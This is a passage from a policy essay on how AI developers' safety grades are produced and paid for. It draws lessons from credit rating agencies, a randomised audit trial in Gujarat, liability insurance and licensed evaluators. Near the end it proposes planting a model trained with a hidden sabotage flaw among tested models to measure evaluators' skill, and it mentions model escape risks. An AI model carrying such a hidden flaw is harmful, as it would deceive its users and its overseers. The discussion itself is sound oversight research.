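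The theory has some support from inside the industry. Thomas McGuire, an executive vice president of Moody's, told an SEC conference in 1995 that regulators' use of ratings was causing a "chronic sickness" in the business. Moody's benefited from the rules, so McGuire had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, although Partnoy suspects the company also feared closer regulation.

S&P's default records show that its ratings rank borrowers well, so Partnoy takes the argument too far when he claims, in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings* (2017), that ratings have little or no informational value. He responds to such evidence by arguing that agencies often downgrade a company after the bad news is public, and that the downgrade itself makes default more likely. This could explain some of the ratings' success over one year, but it is a weaker explanation for their success over seven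 years, since many of those defaults came long after the rating. The licence probably made agencies less careful where the advantage was large and the products were hard to assess, as with the mortgage securities they rated AAA, without making ordinary corporate ratings worthless.

People can also come to trust a mark that has no legal backing. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1901 to test electrical appliances and other products for hazards, and by the early 1920s consumers relied on its label. They were right to treat the label almost as a guarantee, because the laboratory had tested the product against a safety standard and the products in shops had the same design as the ones it tested. An AI developer's grade, by contrast, ranks it against other companies on a mixture of practices, and the customer may be using a model that did not exist when the evaluator collected its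 evidence.

If a government department bought AI only from developers with a B or better, a B would also become a licence to sell to that department. Developers would then pay for a B even if every expert thought the evaluator was useless.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

After the financial crisis, Congress tried to end federal reliance on credit ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 deleted references to ratings from several statutes, and Section 939A ordered every federal agency to replace the references in its own regulations with another standard of creditworthiness.

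Some regulators made a serious attempt to stop banks from relying on ratings alone. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, told banks to judge for themselves whether an issuer had "adequate capacity to meet financial commitments" over the life of the investment, and listed 13 factors to consider. A bank may still consult a rating, but its managers must understand how the security works and how it might perform in a bad economy.

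*Credit Rating Agencies: Regulation and Liability* (Bradshaw, 2020) describes several references elsewhere that were harder to remove and survived in some form. The SEC removed ratings from its definition of what a money market fund may buy, but it requires funds to disclose any rating that their boards considered. Its rule on stress tests still lists a downgrade as an example of an event to prepare for. The Federal Reserve kept a reference in its rules on loan collateral until 2018. Congress's instruction did not cover state laws, and a California statute continued to require the highest short-term rating for certain public debt. Bradshaw concludes that the Act removed most of the explicit references without much reducing reliance on ratings.

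Partnoy blames what he calls stickiness, meaning that thousands of firms have built their systems around ratings and each would find it expensive to switch. Congress also didn't specify a replacement. A small bank can't afford to analyse hundreds of issuers, so it may read the rating first and then write a memo that reaches the same conclusion in different words. Bradshaw cites another legal scholar, Zachary Mollengarden, who argues that Congress misunderstood its own diagnosis. If investors relied on ratings too much, some reliance was presumably still appropriate.

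Partnoy's preferred substitute for credit ratings is the credit spread, the extra interest that investors demand to hold a risky bond. It changes daily and no single firm controls it. AI safety has no equivalent, because nobody trades the risk that a developer will lose control of a model. A reckless company's share price might even rise because it releases products sooner. Insurance premiums might eventually work as a substitute, but only for losses that insurers cover. A regulator that wrote AI safety grades into its rules could therefore find them even harder to remove than credit ratings.

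### Opinions in court, assurance in the market

While the law treated ratings as a test of safety, the agencies told courts that ratings were only opinions. They argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, covers a rating as it covers a newspaper editorial. Bradshaw reports that some courts agreed. An investor who sued in those courts had to prove more than carelessness. Like a public figure suing for libel, the investor had to show that the agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

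The agencies sounded more confident when they addressed investors. According to Bradshaw, Moody's said AAA securities "should survive the equivalent of the U.S. Great Depression". An investor could reasonably take this as assurance, even though Moody's never offered to cover losses.

Anyone selling bonds to the public in the United States must file a document describing them, and an expert whose work appears in it can be liable if that work is misleading. An SEC rule exempted approved rating agencies from this liability until the Dodd-Frank Act repealed it. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. Issuers of asset-backed securities had to disclose ratings in these documents, so public sales of those securities stopped. The SEC quickly told issuers that they could leave the ratings out, at first temporarily and then indefinitely, and the agencies escaped the new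 liability.

Bradshaw sees the refusal as an implicit admission that the agencies sell licences, since a firm that trusted its own work would have less to fear. That is a little unfair, because some highly rated bonds will default even if every rating is excellent. An agency that trusted its work might still refuse if it faced a lawsuit after each default. The episode is better evidence of how much the market had come to depend on ratings, because the SEC gave way rather than let investors buy bonds without them for a few months.

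Calling a rating an opinion doesn't settle whether the agency should be liable for it. A doctor's diagnosis is also an opinion, and a patient can sue if the doctor was negligent, though not merely because the diagnosis was wrong. Partnoy (2009), in *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy*, asked the SEC to hold agencies to the same standard as accountants and lawyers. Courts have moved some way in this direction. Bradshaw finds that more of them now reject the free speech defence, particularly when an agency gave a rating privately to a few investors instead of publishing it. By analogy, an AI evaluator might have more protection for a grade in a public report than for the same grade in a confidential memo to an insurer.

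Accepting legal responsibility wouldn't stop readers from expecting too much. Financial auditors owe their clients a duty of care, yet the public still expects more from an audit than it delivers, a difference accountants call the expectation gap. A clean audit opinion means the auditor has reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, but the company may still be badly run, fail within the year or have employees who are stealing.

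Better auditing can close the gap when the auditor did less than professional standards require, but not when readers expected something no auditor could provide. Both problems can arise with AI safety grades. A reader may expect the Index's graders to have tested the models themselves, which they could do in principle with more money and access. The same reader may also expect an A to rule out a catastrophe, which no evaluator can promise.

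### How press and companies report AI grades

So far, journalists have mostly read AI grades as bad news. The Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* covered the Winter 2025 edition of the Index, in which Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade of C+. It opened with the question of whether AI companies were keeping humanity safe, followed by the answer "Don't bet on it". This treats the grades as an absolute verdict, as reading them as a guarantee would, except that the verdict is negative.

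The same article said that all the companies "ranked below average" for existential safety. Eight companies can't all be below their own average, so the reporter presumably meant that they scored below a C, an average mark at school. The slip is minor, but it shows how easily a reader can switch between comparing companies with each other and with a fixed standard, because a school grade can be read either way.

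Readers are unlikely to take a C+ as a guarantee, so these articles can't show how the public would react to a B+ or an A. High grades are also the ones developers would advertise. Companies currently have little reason to quote the Index, and none of their replies in the Los Angeles Times did. OpenAI said that it tests its models rigorously "both internally and with independent experts". Google DeepMind described its safety framework, and xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies".

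OpenAI's sentence is true as far as anyone can tell, but it omits what the outside testers looked for, how long they had and what they found. The same sentence could describe SecureBio's four days with Astra in 2026 or a four-month investigation. Readers are likely to assume that independent experts would have objected if they had found something alarming, though a confidentiality agreement might prevent them from doing so.

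Unlike the accuracy of the grades, public misreading of them would be cheap to study. A researcher could show one group of people a headline that a developer received the best safety grade of nine companies. A second group would see the same headline with a sentence explaining that the grade doesn't state how likely harm is. Both groups would then say whether they thought an outside body had found the developer's models safe. If the extra sentence reduced the share who said yes from 50% to 40%, detecting the difference with the usual 80% power would take

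n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

people in each group. An online survey could recruit them within days. An evaluator that cares about being misunderstood could run this test before choosing between letters, percentages and plain ranks.

### Do sophisticated readers discount grades?

Defenders of grades can reply that the main users understand a grade's limits. Bond markets are mainly institutional, as White pointed out, and professional investors can look beyond a bond's letter grade when they judge its risk. There is evidence that they do, since bond investors corrected at least partly for agencies' leniency towards long-standing clients and for the stricter standards agencies applied after 1985.

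Professional investors also bought most of the mortgage securities that failed, and they paid extra for second AAA ratings that gave no protection. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms had "blindly relied" on the rating agencies. Investors seem to discount ratings when they can check them against decades of experience with similar companies. They seem to trust ratings when the product is new and complicated, which is much closer to the situation with AI developers.

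Readers who know a grade's limits may still rely on it. Partnoy told the SEC that market participants rely on ratings "even when they know better". A fund manager whose mandate requires investment grade has to sell a bond that is downgraded below that level, even if she thinks selling is foolish. She also has a personal reason to follow the ratings while they are high. If she buys an AAA bond and it fails, she can point out that everybody else owned it, but if she rejects one that does well, she has to explain the lost income to her clients.

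A company's head of security could end up in the same position. eWeek advises businesses to ask suppliers for current test results, independent testing where it exists, and explanations of any changes to their safety commitments. A well-staffed bank can do this, but if its purchasing policy also requires a grade of C or better, its security team may reject a well-protected product from a developer with a D+ and may struggle to justify the cost of investigating one from a developer with a B.

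## Changing who picks and pays the evaluator

If a purchasing policy requires a C or better, developers gain more from finding a lenient evaluator. They couldn't shop for one if someone else made the choice, and evaluators would have less reason to please a developer that didn't control their income. The best evidence on changing both who picks and who pays the evaluator comes from a randomised trial involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and report it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

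### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports them to the regulator. Before the trial, every factory chose and paid its own auditor. The written rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified each team every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence.

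Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

The trial covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half stayed in the old system. For the other half, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements in unannounced visits called back-checks, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

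Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to file such a reading. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer report on the same trial, shows that 73% of auditors' soot and dust readings under the old system were in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-checks. Under the new system, the figures were 39% and 14%. Auditors had become much more honest, though many still seem to have understated their readings.

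Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked in both systems at once. They reported violations more often at factories under the new rules, so the improvement can't be due only to more honest auditors joining the scheme.

Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

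Nearly all of the reduction came from factories far above the limit, so the share that complied hardly changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. For violations of less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. An honest audit therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to serious penalties. Similarly, an honest D would probably have little effect on an AI developer's conduct unless customers, insurers or regulators treated it differently from a B.

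### Why the parts are hard to separate

Random assignment, the back-checks and the fixed fee, which was nearly double the old price, all began together, so the first year's results can't show how much each contributed. When accuracy pay began a year later, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but something else could have changed at the same time.

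The parts of the reform probably depend on each other, so a government that copied only one shouldn't expect an 80% fall in false reports. An auditor who gets a higher fee and faces no checks can keep the money and go on inventing readings. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win work, even with some back-checks. Random assignment alone wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for laboratory tests.

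Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 of benefits, though they call these figures "far from definitive". They warn that the effects might fade after two years if back-checkers began colluding with auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor and the factory pays a fixed fee, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research centre. The factory still pays for the audit, but it can't choose the auditor or make the fee depend on the result.

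### From factories to AI developers

Back-checks could catch an evaluator that claimed to have run tests it never ran, but they couldn't easily show that a B should have been a C. Two honest evaluators can read the same evidence about an AI developer and disagree by a letter grade, as SaferAI and the Index's reviewers nearly did over Google DeepMind and Meta. Wastewater readings are easier to check because a second team can measure the same wastewater a week later and get a similar number.

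Random checks are also weaker when an evaluator does few assessments. A Gujarat team could audit up to 15 factories three times a year, so back-checking 20% of its visits would mean up to about nine checks a year. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that did three assessments a year would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of going a year without a check.

The starting point also differs, because Gujarat's auditors were often not doing the work, and nobody has found anything like this among the main AI evaluators. Duflo and colleagues expected less misreporting by the large, mostly non-profit institutions that audited Gujarat's biggest factories, and most private AI evaluators are also non-profits. The size of the Gujarat effect probably won't carry over, but the result for firms that worked in both systems is still relevant because it shows how much the same auditors' reports can depend on who hired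 them.

The table compares the main ways to arrange choice and payment.

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator gains from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A lottery | Usually the developer, at a fixed fee | Little, without checks or accuracy pay |
| Mandatory rotation | The developer, for a limited time | The developer | Less embarrassment when a successor arrives |
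| Pooled levy | The fund | All developers | More work, if the fund monitors quality |
| Government | A public agency | Taxpayers | Reputation and political support |
| Users of the grade | Customers or investors | The same users | Renewed subscriptions |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors | Reputation and further grants |
| Insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | Repeat work from a client that loses money on mistakes |
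| Licensed evaluators | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | It keeps its licence |

### Random assignment

After the financial crisis, the United States came close to adopting a similar system for credit ratings. Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a law firm's summary of part of the Dodd-Frank Act, explains that Congress told the SEC to study whether a public utility or an industry body could assign rating agencies to structured products. The SEC had to introduce this system unless it decided that an alternative would serve investors better.

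SEC staff published the study, *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), two and a half years after the Act. According to another law firm, Orrick, it weighed three options, which were assigning agencies, changing how they were paid, and modifying an existing programme that gives other agencies access to the information an issuer shares with the one it hired. The staff recommended a roundtable, and the SEC held one in May 2013, so regulators were still discussing assignment nearly three years after Congress had made it the default. Legislators who want random assignment for AI evaluators would do better to write it into the law than to ask for a study.

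The information-sharing programme is also worth copying. A law could let unpaid graders see any confidential test results that a developer gives a paid evaluator, under the same confidentiality terms. The developer would then find it harder to dismiss a low unsolicited grade by saying the grader hadn't seen the evidence.

Random assignment prevents developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator only if they can't veto evaluators. Suppose three evaluators differ in strictness, with a standard deviation of σ, and the developer knows how strict each one is. If it can choose freely, it will pick the most lenient and raise its grade by an average of 0.85σ. If it can only reject one evaluator before the random draw, it will reject the strictest, and its grade will still be 0.42σ too high on average, which is half the benefit of a free choice. A developer may have a good reason to object to an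 evaluator, such as a conflict of interest or poor security, but somebody else should decide whether the objection is valid.

A lottery also makes grades depend on luck. Suppose each evaluator's error has a standard deviation of one notch, as in the earlier calculations. If two equally safe developers draw different evaluators, there is a 48% chance that their scores will be more than a notch apart. These errors average out when a regulator compares hundreds of factories, but they matter a lot when there are only nine companies. Averaging two evaluators' scores for each developer would reduce the chance to 32%. Having the same evaluators grade every developer would be fairer still, although all the developers would then share the evaluators' mistakes.

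A lottery may have too few evaluators to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, and the private organisations specialise. Apollo Research, for example, looks mainly for deception. A lottery for an assessment of biological risks might have only one or two serious candidates. Learning how a developer works also takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complex settings like this. However, longer terms would also give evaluators more time to become friendly with the developer's staff.

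### Mandatory rotation

Under a rotation rule, a developer can choose its evaluator but must switch to another after a fixed period. A 2013 European Union regulation applies such a rule to one part of the credit rating market, re-securitisations, which are securities backed by other securitised debt. An agency may rate new re-securitisations from the same source for at most four years.

In theory, rotation makes each client less valuable to the evaluator. As shown earlier, an evaluator with three permanent clients that pay equal yearly fees gains from leniency if the chance of exposure is below 33%. At a 10% discount rate, losing a permanent client costs it ten years' fees in today's money. If every client had to leave after three years, losing one at the end of the first year would cost only two more fees, worth about 1.7 today. If new clients kept replacing the old ones, the threshold would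 fall to about 6%. Rotation also brings in a new evaluator that might notice what the previous one missed.

The calculation fails if new clients choose the evaluator because it was lenient with the old ones. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, yet over a quarter of its readings were false. A factory that had to replace its auditor could find another lenient one.

Rotation could be even weaker for AI because there are only a few qualified evaluators. If three took turns, each would expect the same developer back in a few years, and each might hesitate to expose the failings of a predecessor that would soon review its own work. Rotation still helps against loyalty that builds slowly, as Mählmann found in credit rating, where long-standing clients got better ratings without defaulting less. But an outsider should also assign the evaluators, since rotation alone does little to stop developers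 from shopping for a lenient one.

### A pooled levy

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At the spending levels the paper cites, the largest companies would each pay about $10 million to $50 million, comparable to what big listed companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose, pay and rotate the evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, could provide the first money.

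The levy could pay for more evaluation than exists today. Four companies paying those amounts would raise $40 million to $200 million a year, compared with the UK AI Security Institute's budget of about £66 million. But capital spending is a poor measure of risk. A developer that rents computing power may have little capital spending and so pay much less than a rival that builds data centres. A charge based on the computing power used for training, whether owned or rented, would be harder to avoid.

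A fund stops a single developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator, but developers still share an interest in lenient standards. If they can stop contributing, or hold most of the seats on the board, they can act together to reward lenient evaluators. A mandatory levy and a board without a developer majority would protect the fund better. The Gujarat trial tested neither safeguard, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves.

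Some conflicts of interest also remain no matter who pays the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie point out that an evaluator that recruits from AI companies may hire people who still own shares in those companies, since employees often can't sell straight away. They also worry about evaluators who later take jobs at companies they have assessed. The fund could refuse to assign a case to anyone who owns shares in the developer, but with only a few hundred specialists available, this rule would sometimes exclude the people who know the most.

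A fund also has to decide how to judge evaluators' work. If it pays the same for careless and careful assessments, evaluators lose their reason to please developers without gaining a reason to be accurate. The fund would still be well placed to tie pay to accuracy, because it would employ all the evaluators and could compare them.

### Taxpayers, customers and donors

Government evaluators don't need developers' fees, and a law can give them access that a private body would have to negotiate. These advantages weren't enough in Gujarat, where the High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because government inspections were thought to have failed. A second experiment, run alongside the audit trial, raised the average number of inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The regulator sent more than twice as many formal violation notices but imposed few additional serious penalties.

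In preliminary results, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the extra visits reduced pollution by 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The estimate was too uncertain to rule out either no effect or an effect as large as that of better audits. A government evaluator might similarly find problems that no official was willing to act on.

Governments also have reasons to be lenient. A minister who wants data centres built, or a defence department that relies on a model, may not welcome a bad grade. But a government institute can assess every developer with the same team, which suits a market with nine companies. It can hire specialists on long contracts without worrying about which developer will be next year's client. If it published its methods and findings, outsiders could see when political pressure had changed a grade, but Brundage and colleagues report that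 governments seldom publish much about their assessments.

Payment by users is harder to judge because nearly all the evidence comes from credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This supports the idea that fees affect ratings, but Qin and Zhou found that the investor-paid agency wasn't consistently more accurate.

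For AI, a group of hospitals or banks could jointly hire an evaluator and keep the detailed report to themselves. This might work for a dozen large customers even though selling a single letter grade to the public wouldn't. The customers could require the developer to cooperate as part of their contracts. But they would mostly pay to investigate harms to themselves, such as false medical advice or leaked records. A bank has little reason to pay to find out whether its supplier's model could help someone attack a stranger's computer network.

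Donors are more willing to pay for work on risks to strangers, and public grades that developers don't pay for now depend heavily on donations. But Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for an industry-wide system. An endowment would make an evaluator less dependent on donors' yearly decisions. In 2012 two Bertelsmann foundations proposed a non-profit agency to rate government debt, with an endowment of about $400 million to cover running costs of $15 million to $25 million a year. They hadn't found enough support by 2015, and the project ended.

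An AI evaluator with the Youth AI Safety Institute's budget of $20 million a year would need an endowment of about $400 million, assuming a 5% return. One or two very rich donors could afford that, but their money wouldn't give the evaluator access to developers' internal records.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Under the arrangements described so far, whoever pays the evaluator doesn't lose money when a risky developer gets a good assessment. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that compulsory liability insurance would change this. He is also one of the many co-authors on Brundage and colleagues' paper, which also singles out insurers for attention, so the two papers aren't independent endorsements.

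Under his proposal, frontier developers would have to carry a minimum amount of insurance against harm they cause to others. The insurer would investigate the developer, or hire an evaluator to do it, and set a premium. An insurer that underestimated the risk would pay more in claims than it expected, and one that overestimated it would lose the developer to a competing insurer. The insurer could make safety improvements a condition of the policy and keep monitoring the developer while the policy was in force. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay their claims, and it could do both without judging whether a particular model was safe.

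Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which supporters of developer-paid evaluation also cite. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which fire insurers backed because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, and Weil thinks this still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt. AI is different because a rogue model could attack a company that never bought anything from its developer.

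Car insurance handles harm to strangers better. Nearly every American state requires drivers to insure against the harm they cause to others, so insurers pay when a car hits a pedestrian. This gives insurers a financial reason to protect pedestrians, even though a driver might not pay extra to do so. Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they prevent crashes with pedestrians.

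Weil argues that insurers could set premiums without a history of AI disasters, since they covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had loss records for them. They need only a price at which they are willing to sell coverage, and they can charge more when they are unsure of the risk. A developer could then lower its premium by allowing better testing. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company, and a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. This would solve some of the problems with outdated grades.

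Developers can still shop among insurers. If three honest insurers estimate a developer's risk and the developer buys from the cheapest, it will tend to pick the one that underestimated the risk most. The inflation formula for shopping among evaluators applies here with the sign reversed. Unlike an evaluator, an insurer that underestimates risk eventually loses money on claims, and it will either raise its prices or go out of business. That correction works well in car insurance, where claims arrive every day, but with nine developers and rare disasters, an insurer could underprice for years without finding out.

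Having its own capital at risk doesn't guarantee that a company will judge well either. AIG stood to lose enormous sums if the mortgage securities it had agreed to cover failed, but it still misjudged them badly. Weil accepts that insurance works only with the right design, including adequate capital and costs that the developer shares. AI developers would also be hard to insure as a group, because a shared flaw could lead to claims against several at once.

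Weil concedes that insurance has an even larger gap for catastrophes. Premiums are unlikely to reflect disasters too large for the insurer to cover. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, and its policy pays out at most $10 billion. The trillion-dollar risk adds $100 million a year to the expected harm, but only $1 million to the expected payouts that the premium has to cover.

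| Risk | Expected harm per year | Insurer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of harm | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion of harm | $100 million | $1 million |
| Total | $110 million | $11 million |

A premium equal to the insurer's expected cost would cover a tenth of the expected harm. Halving the risk of the larger disaster would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $500,000 on its premium.

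Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of extreme risks. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a disaster that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, and having the government share losses too large for the market. Courts could award punitive damages after near misses, based on how bad the outcome could have been. These measures would narrow the gap, but, as Weil acknowledges, a developer can't pay damages if the disaster has destroyed the courts.

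His most hopeful argument is that precautions against ordinary losses also reduce extreme ones. Better containment during tests, for example, would help prevent both a small break-in and a much worse escape. This is probably true of security and monitoring, but it is less convincing for choices that carry little insurable risk in the near term, such as using AI systems to design more capable successors. An insurer would have little financial reason to object until the new system began harming people outside the company.

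A premium also differs from a safety grade because it depends on how many people use the developer's products. A careful company with a billion users could pay more than a reckless one with a million. But unlike an ordinary letter grade, a premium puts a price on expected harm. The insurer could use that estimate to commission honest evaluations from existing specialists. This wouldn't immediately increase the number of specialists, but it would give them a client that wants to know about problems before signing the policy.

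### Letting developers choose a licensed evaluator

Others want to let developers keep choosing their evaluators but have the government regulate those evaluators. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a version in 2023, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, promotes a similar one. The government would set the safety outcomes it wanted and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check them. Developers would choose and pay an IVO, which could lose its licence if it failed to deliver the required outcomes.

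The case for this is reasonable. Developers understand frontier AI better than legislators do, and detailed rules could be out of date within months. IVOs that compete for clients have a reason to develop better tests. A developer can also leave an IVO that is slow or doesn't understand its systems, whereas a lottery might assign it the same one again. Freedman also argues that IVOs could separate factual questions about safety from political decisions about what to do. In the Hadfield and Clark version, the private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer, whereas Fathom's could do little except drop the client.

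In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that competition would push evaluators to be lenient. Once an IVO meets the government's minimum, its clients mainly want a certificate quickly and cheaply. Some customers might even prefer a developer with a lenient IVO, because they want more features and don't bear most of the risk. Scholl also doubts that licensing can keep factual questions from becoming political, noting that good evidence for vaccines hasn't stopped political arguments about them.

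Gujarat's old system was uncomfortably similar to the IVO model. The government set the limits and licensed the auditors, factories chose and paid them, and an auditor could lose its licence for false reports. Competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements it was supposed to contain. Defenders of IVOs could reply that Gujarat's regulator rarely checked the reports, and that a serious regulator would. But Weil argues that a government with the expertise to police IVOs would need them much less.

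He overstates this a little. A regulator needs fewer experts to check a sample of someone else's work than to do all the work itself, and the Gujarat back-checks covered only a fifth of the readings. The more serious obstacle is the small number of evaluators. If only three IVOs could assess a frontier developer, regulators would hesitate to revoke one's licence because only two would be left. Scholl describes the same reluctance in accounting, where governments have avoided destroying large firms because so few would remain. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

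Randomisation would stop developers from choosing lenient IVOs, but Scholl says it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve AI testing. That is true of a simple lottery with a flat fee, which gives an IVO no commercial reason to invent a better test. In the second year of the Gujarat trial, auditors couldn't compete for factories but could earn more by being accurate, which suggests a way round the problem. More auditors volunteered than the scheme could use in both years, so the lottery didn't drive them away. A regulator could also let evaluators with better records enter the lottery more often.

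Such competition needs a way to measure accuracy, and AI has no equivalent of a second water sample. The longer Gujarat report describes an idea from the economist David Rahman that might help. A shop owner who wants to test a cashier can secretly add $20 to the till and see whether the cashier reports the surplus. A regulator could ask researchers to train a model with a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to sabotage code for one particular customer, and mix it in with the models that evaluators receive. Evaluators that found the flaw could get more assignments or higher pay. This would test their technical skill much better than their judgement of a company's management, but they would be competing to find problems, and developers would not decide which evaluators were rewarded.

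## Checking evaluators and limiting what a grade claims

Taking the choice of evaluator away from developers would require a law or an industry-wide agreement. Until one exists, a developer that wants a grade will probably choose and pay the evaluator. Other safeguards can still make an inflated grade easier to detect and harder to misread. Most come from financial auditing, and there is little evidence on how well they would work for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk management standards call for independent review but give little guidance on how to secure genuine independence.

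### Fees, consulting and personal ties

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard against bias to adopt. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independent AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Under the standard, payment also should not depend on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, Transluce and SecureBio, recommends the standard as a basis for contracts with developers. However, evaluators largely wrote these rules for themselves. Disclosure also doesn't remove a conflict, and readers who know how much the developer paid still can't tell how far to discount the grade.

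A stricter safeguard is to limit the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one client. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields typically use a benchmark of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If all clients paid the same, an evaluator would need at least ten to meet the 10% limit, or seven to meet the 15% limit. Even if all nine companies in the AI Safety Index hired the same evaluator and paid equally, each would provide 11% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators could take on other work.

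The limit reduces the temptation to be lenient. By the earlier calculation, an evaluator with three equal clients profits from leniency if the chance of exposure is below 33%, and this threshold falls to 10% with ten equal clients. The calculation assumes that an exposed evaluator would lose its other work too, which may not be true of a large accounting firm. The limit also doesn't stop a developer from shopping among honest evaluators.

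Banning evaluators from consulting for the developers they grade addresses a different conflict. An evaluator that helps a developer design its safeguards and then grades them is partly grading its own work, and it may go easy on the developer to win more consulting work. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to set up an evaluation practice. If that practice graded Anthropic, the ban would prevent Accenture from also selling Anthropic advice.

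Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between a developer and its evaluator. Because the field has only a few hundred specialists, a long wait could exclude many of the best. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of a developer do narrow technical work on an assessment but not lead it. The lead evaluator could not directly own shares in the developer, and everyone else would disclose theirs. They also suggest requiring lead evaluators to sign their findings, citing a study of financial auditing in which a signature requirement improved results.

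None of these rules covers informal ties. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing how evaluators and developers' employees often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which AI risks matter. An evaluator can therefore share a developer's blind spots even if the developer doesn't pay it. Hiring people from other fields would help more than requiring more disclosure.

### A register of every commission

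Shopping for grades would be harder if developers couldn't hide the ones they dislike. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record a plan before testing begins, as scientists do when they preregister studies. The plan would include the question, the version of the system and the evidence needed, and evaluators would have to justify any later changes. Registering contracts in a similar way would expose shopping. Before work begins, the evaluator would enter the developer's name, the scope of the assessment and the due date in a public register, and later add the grade.

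Suppose a developer commissions three grades and gets a C, a C+ and a B−. Without a register, it can publish the B− and withhold the other two. With one, anybody can see that the average is 2.33, a C+. If the evaluators are unbiased and their errors are independent, the average is also unbiased, and its typical error is 0.58 times a single evaluator's. The highest of the three, which the developer could publish alone without a register, is too high on average by 0.85 times a single evaluator's typical error.

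The register must include abandoned assessments, because a developer that sees a bad draft could otherwise cancel the contract before the grade is final. It should leave room to explain why an assessment was abandoned, since the evaluator may have had poor security or missed its deadlines.

This arithmetic is the main evidence for a register, and nobody appears to have tried one for AI grades. A register wouldn't stop evaluators from inflating grades to keep clients, or developers from asking around about which evaluators are lenient before signing a contract. Evaluators could start a register by refusing contracts that forbid an entry, but developers could then hire an evaluator that hadn't joined.

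### Inspecting the evaluators

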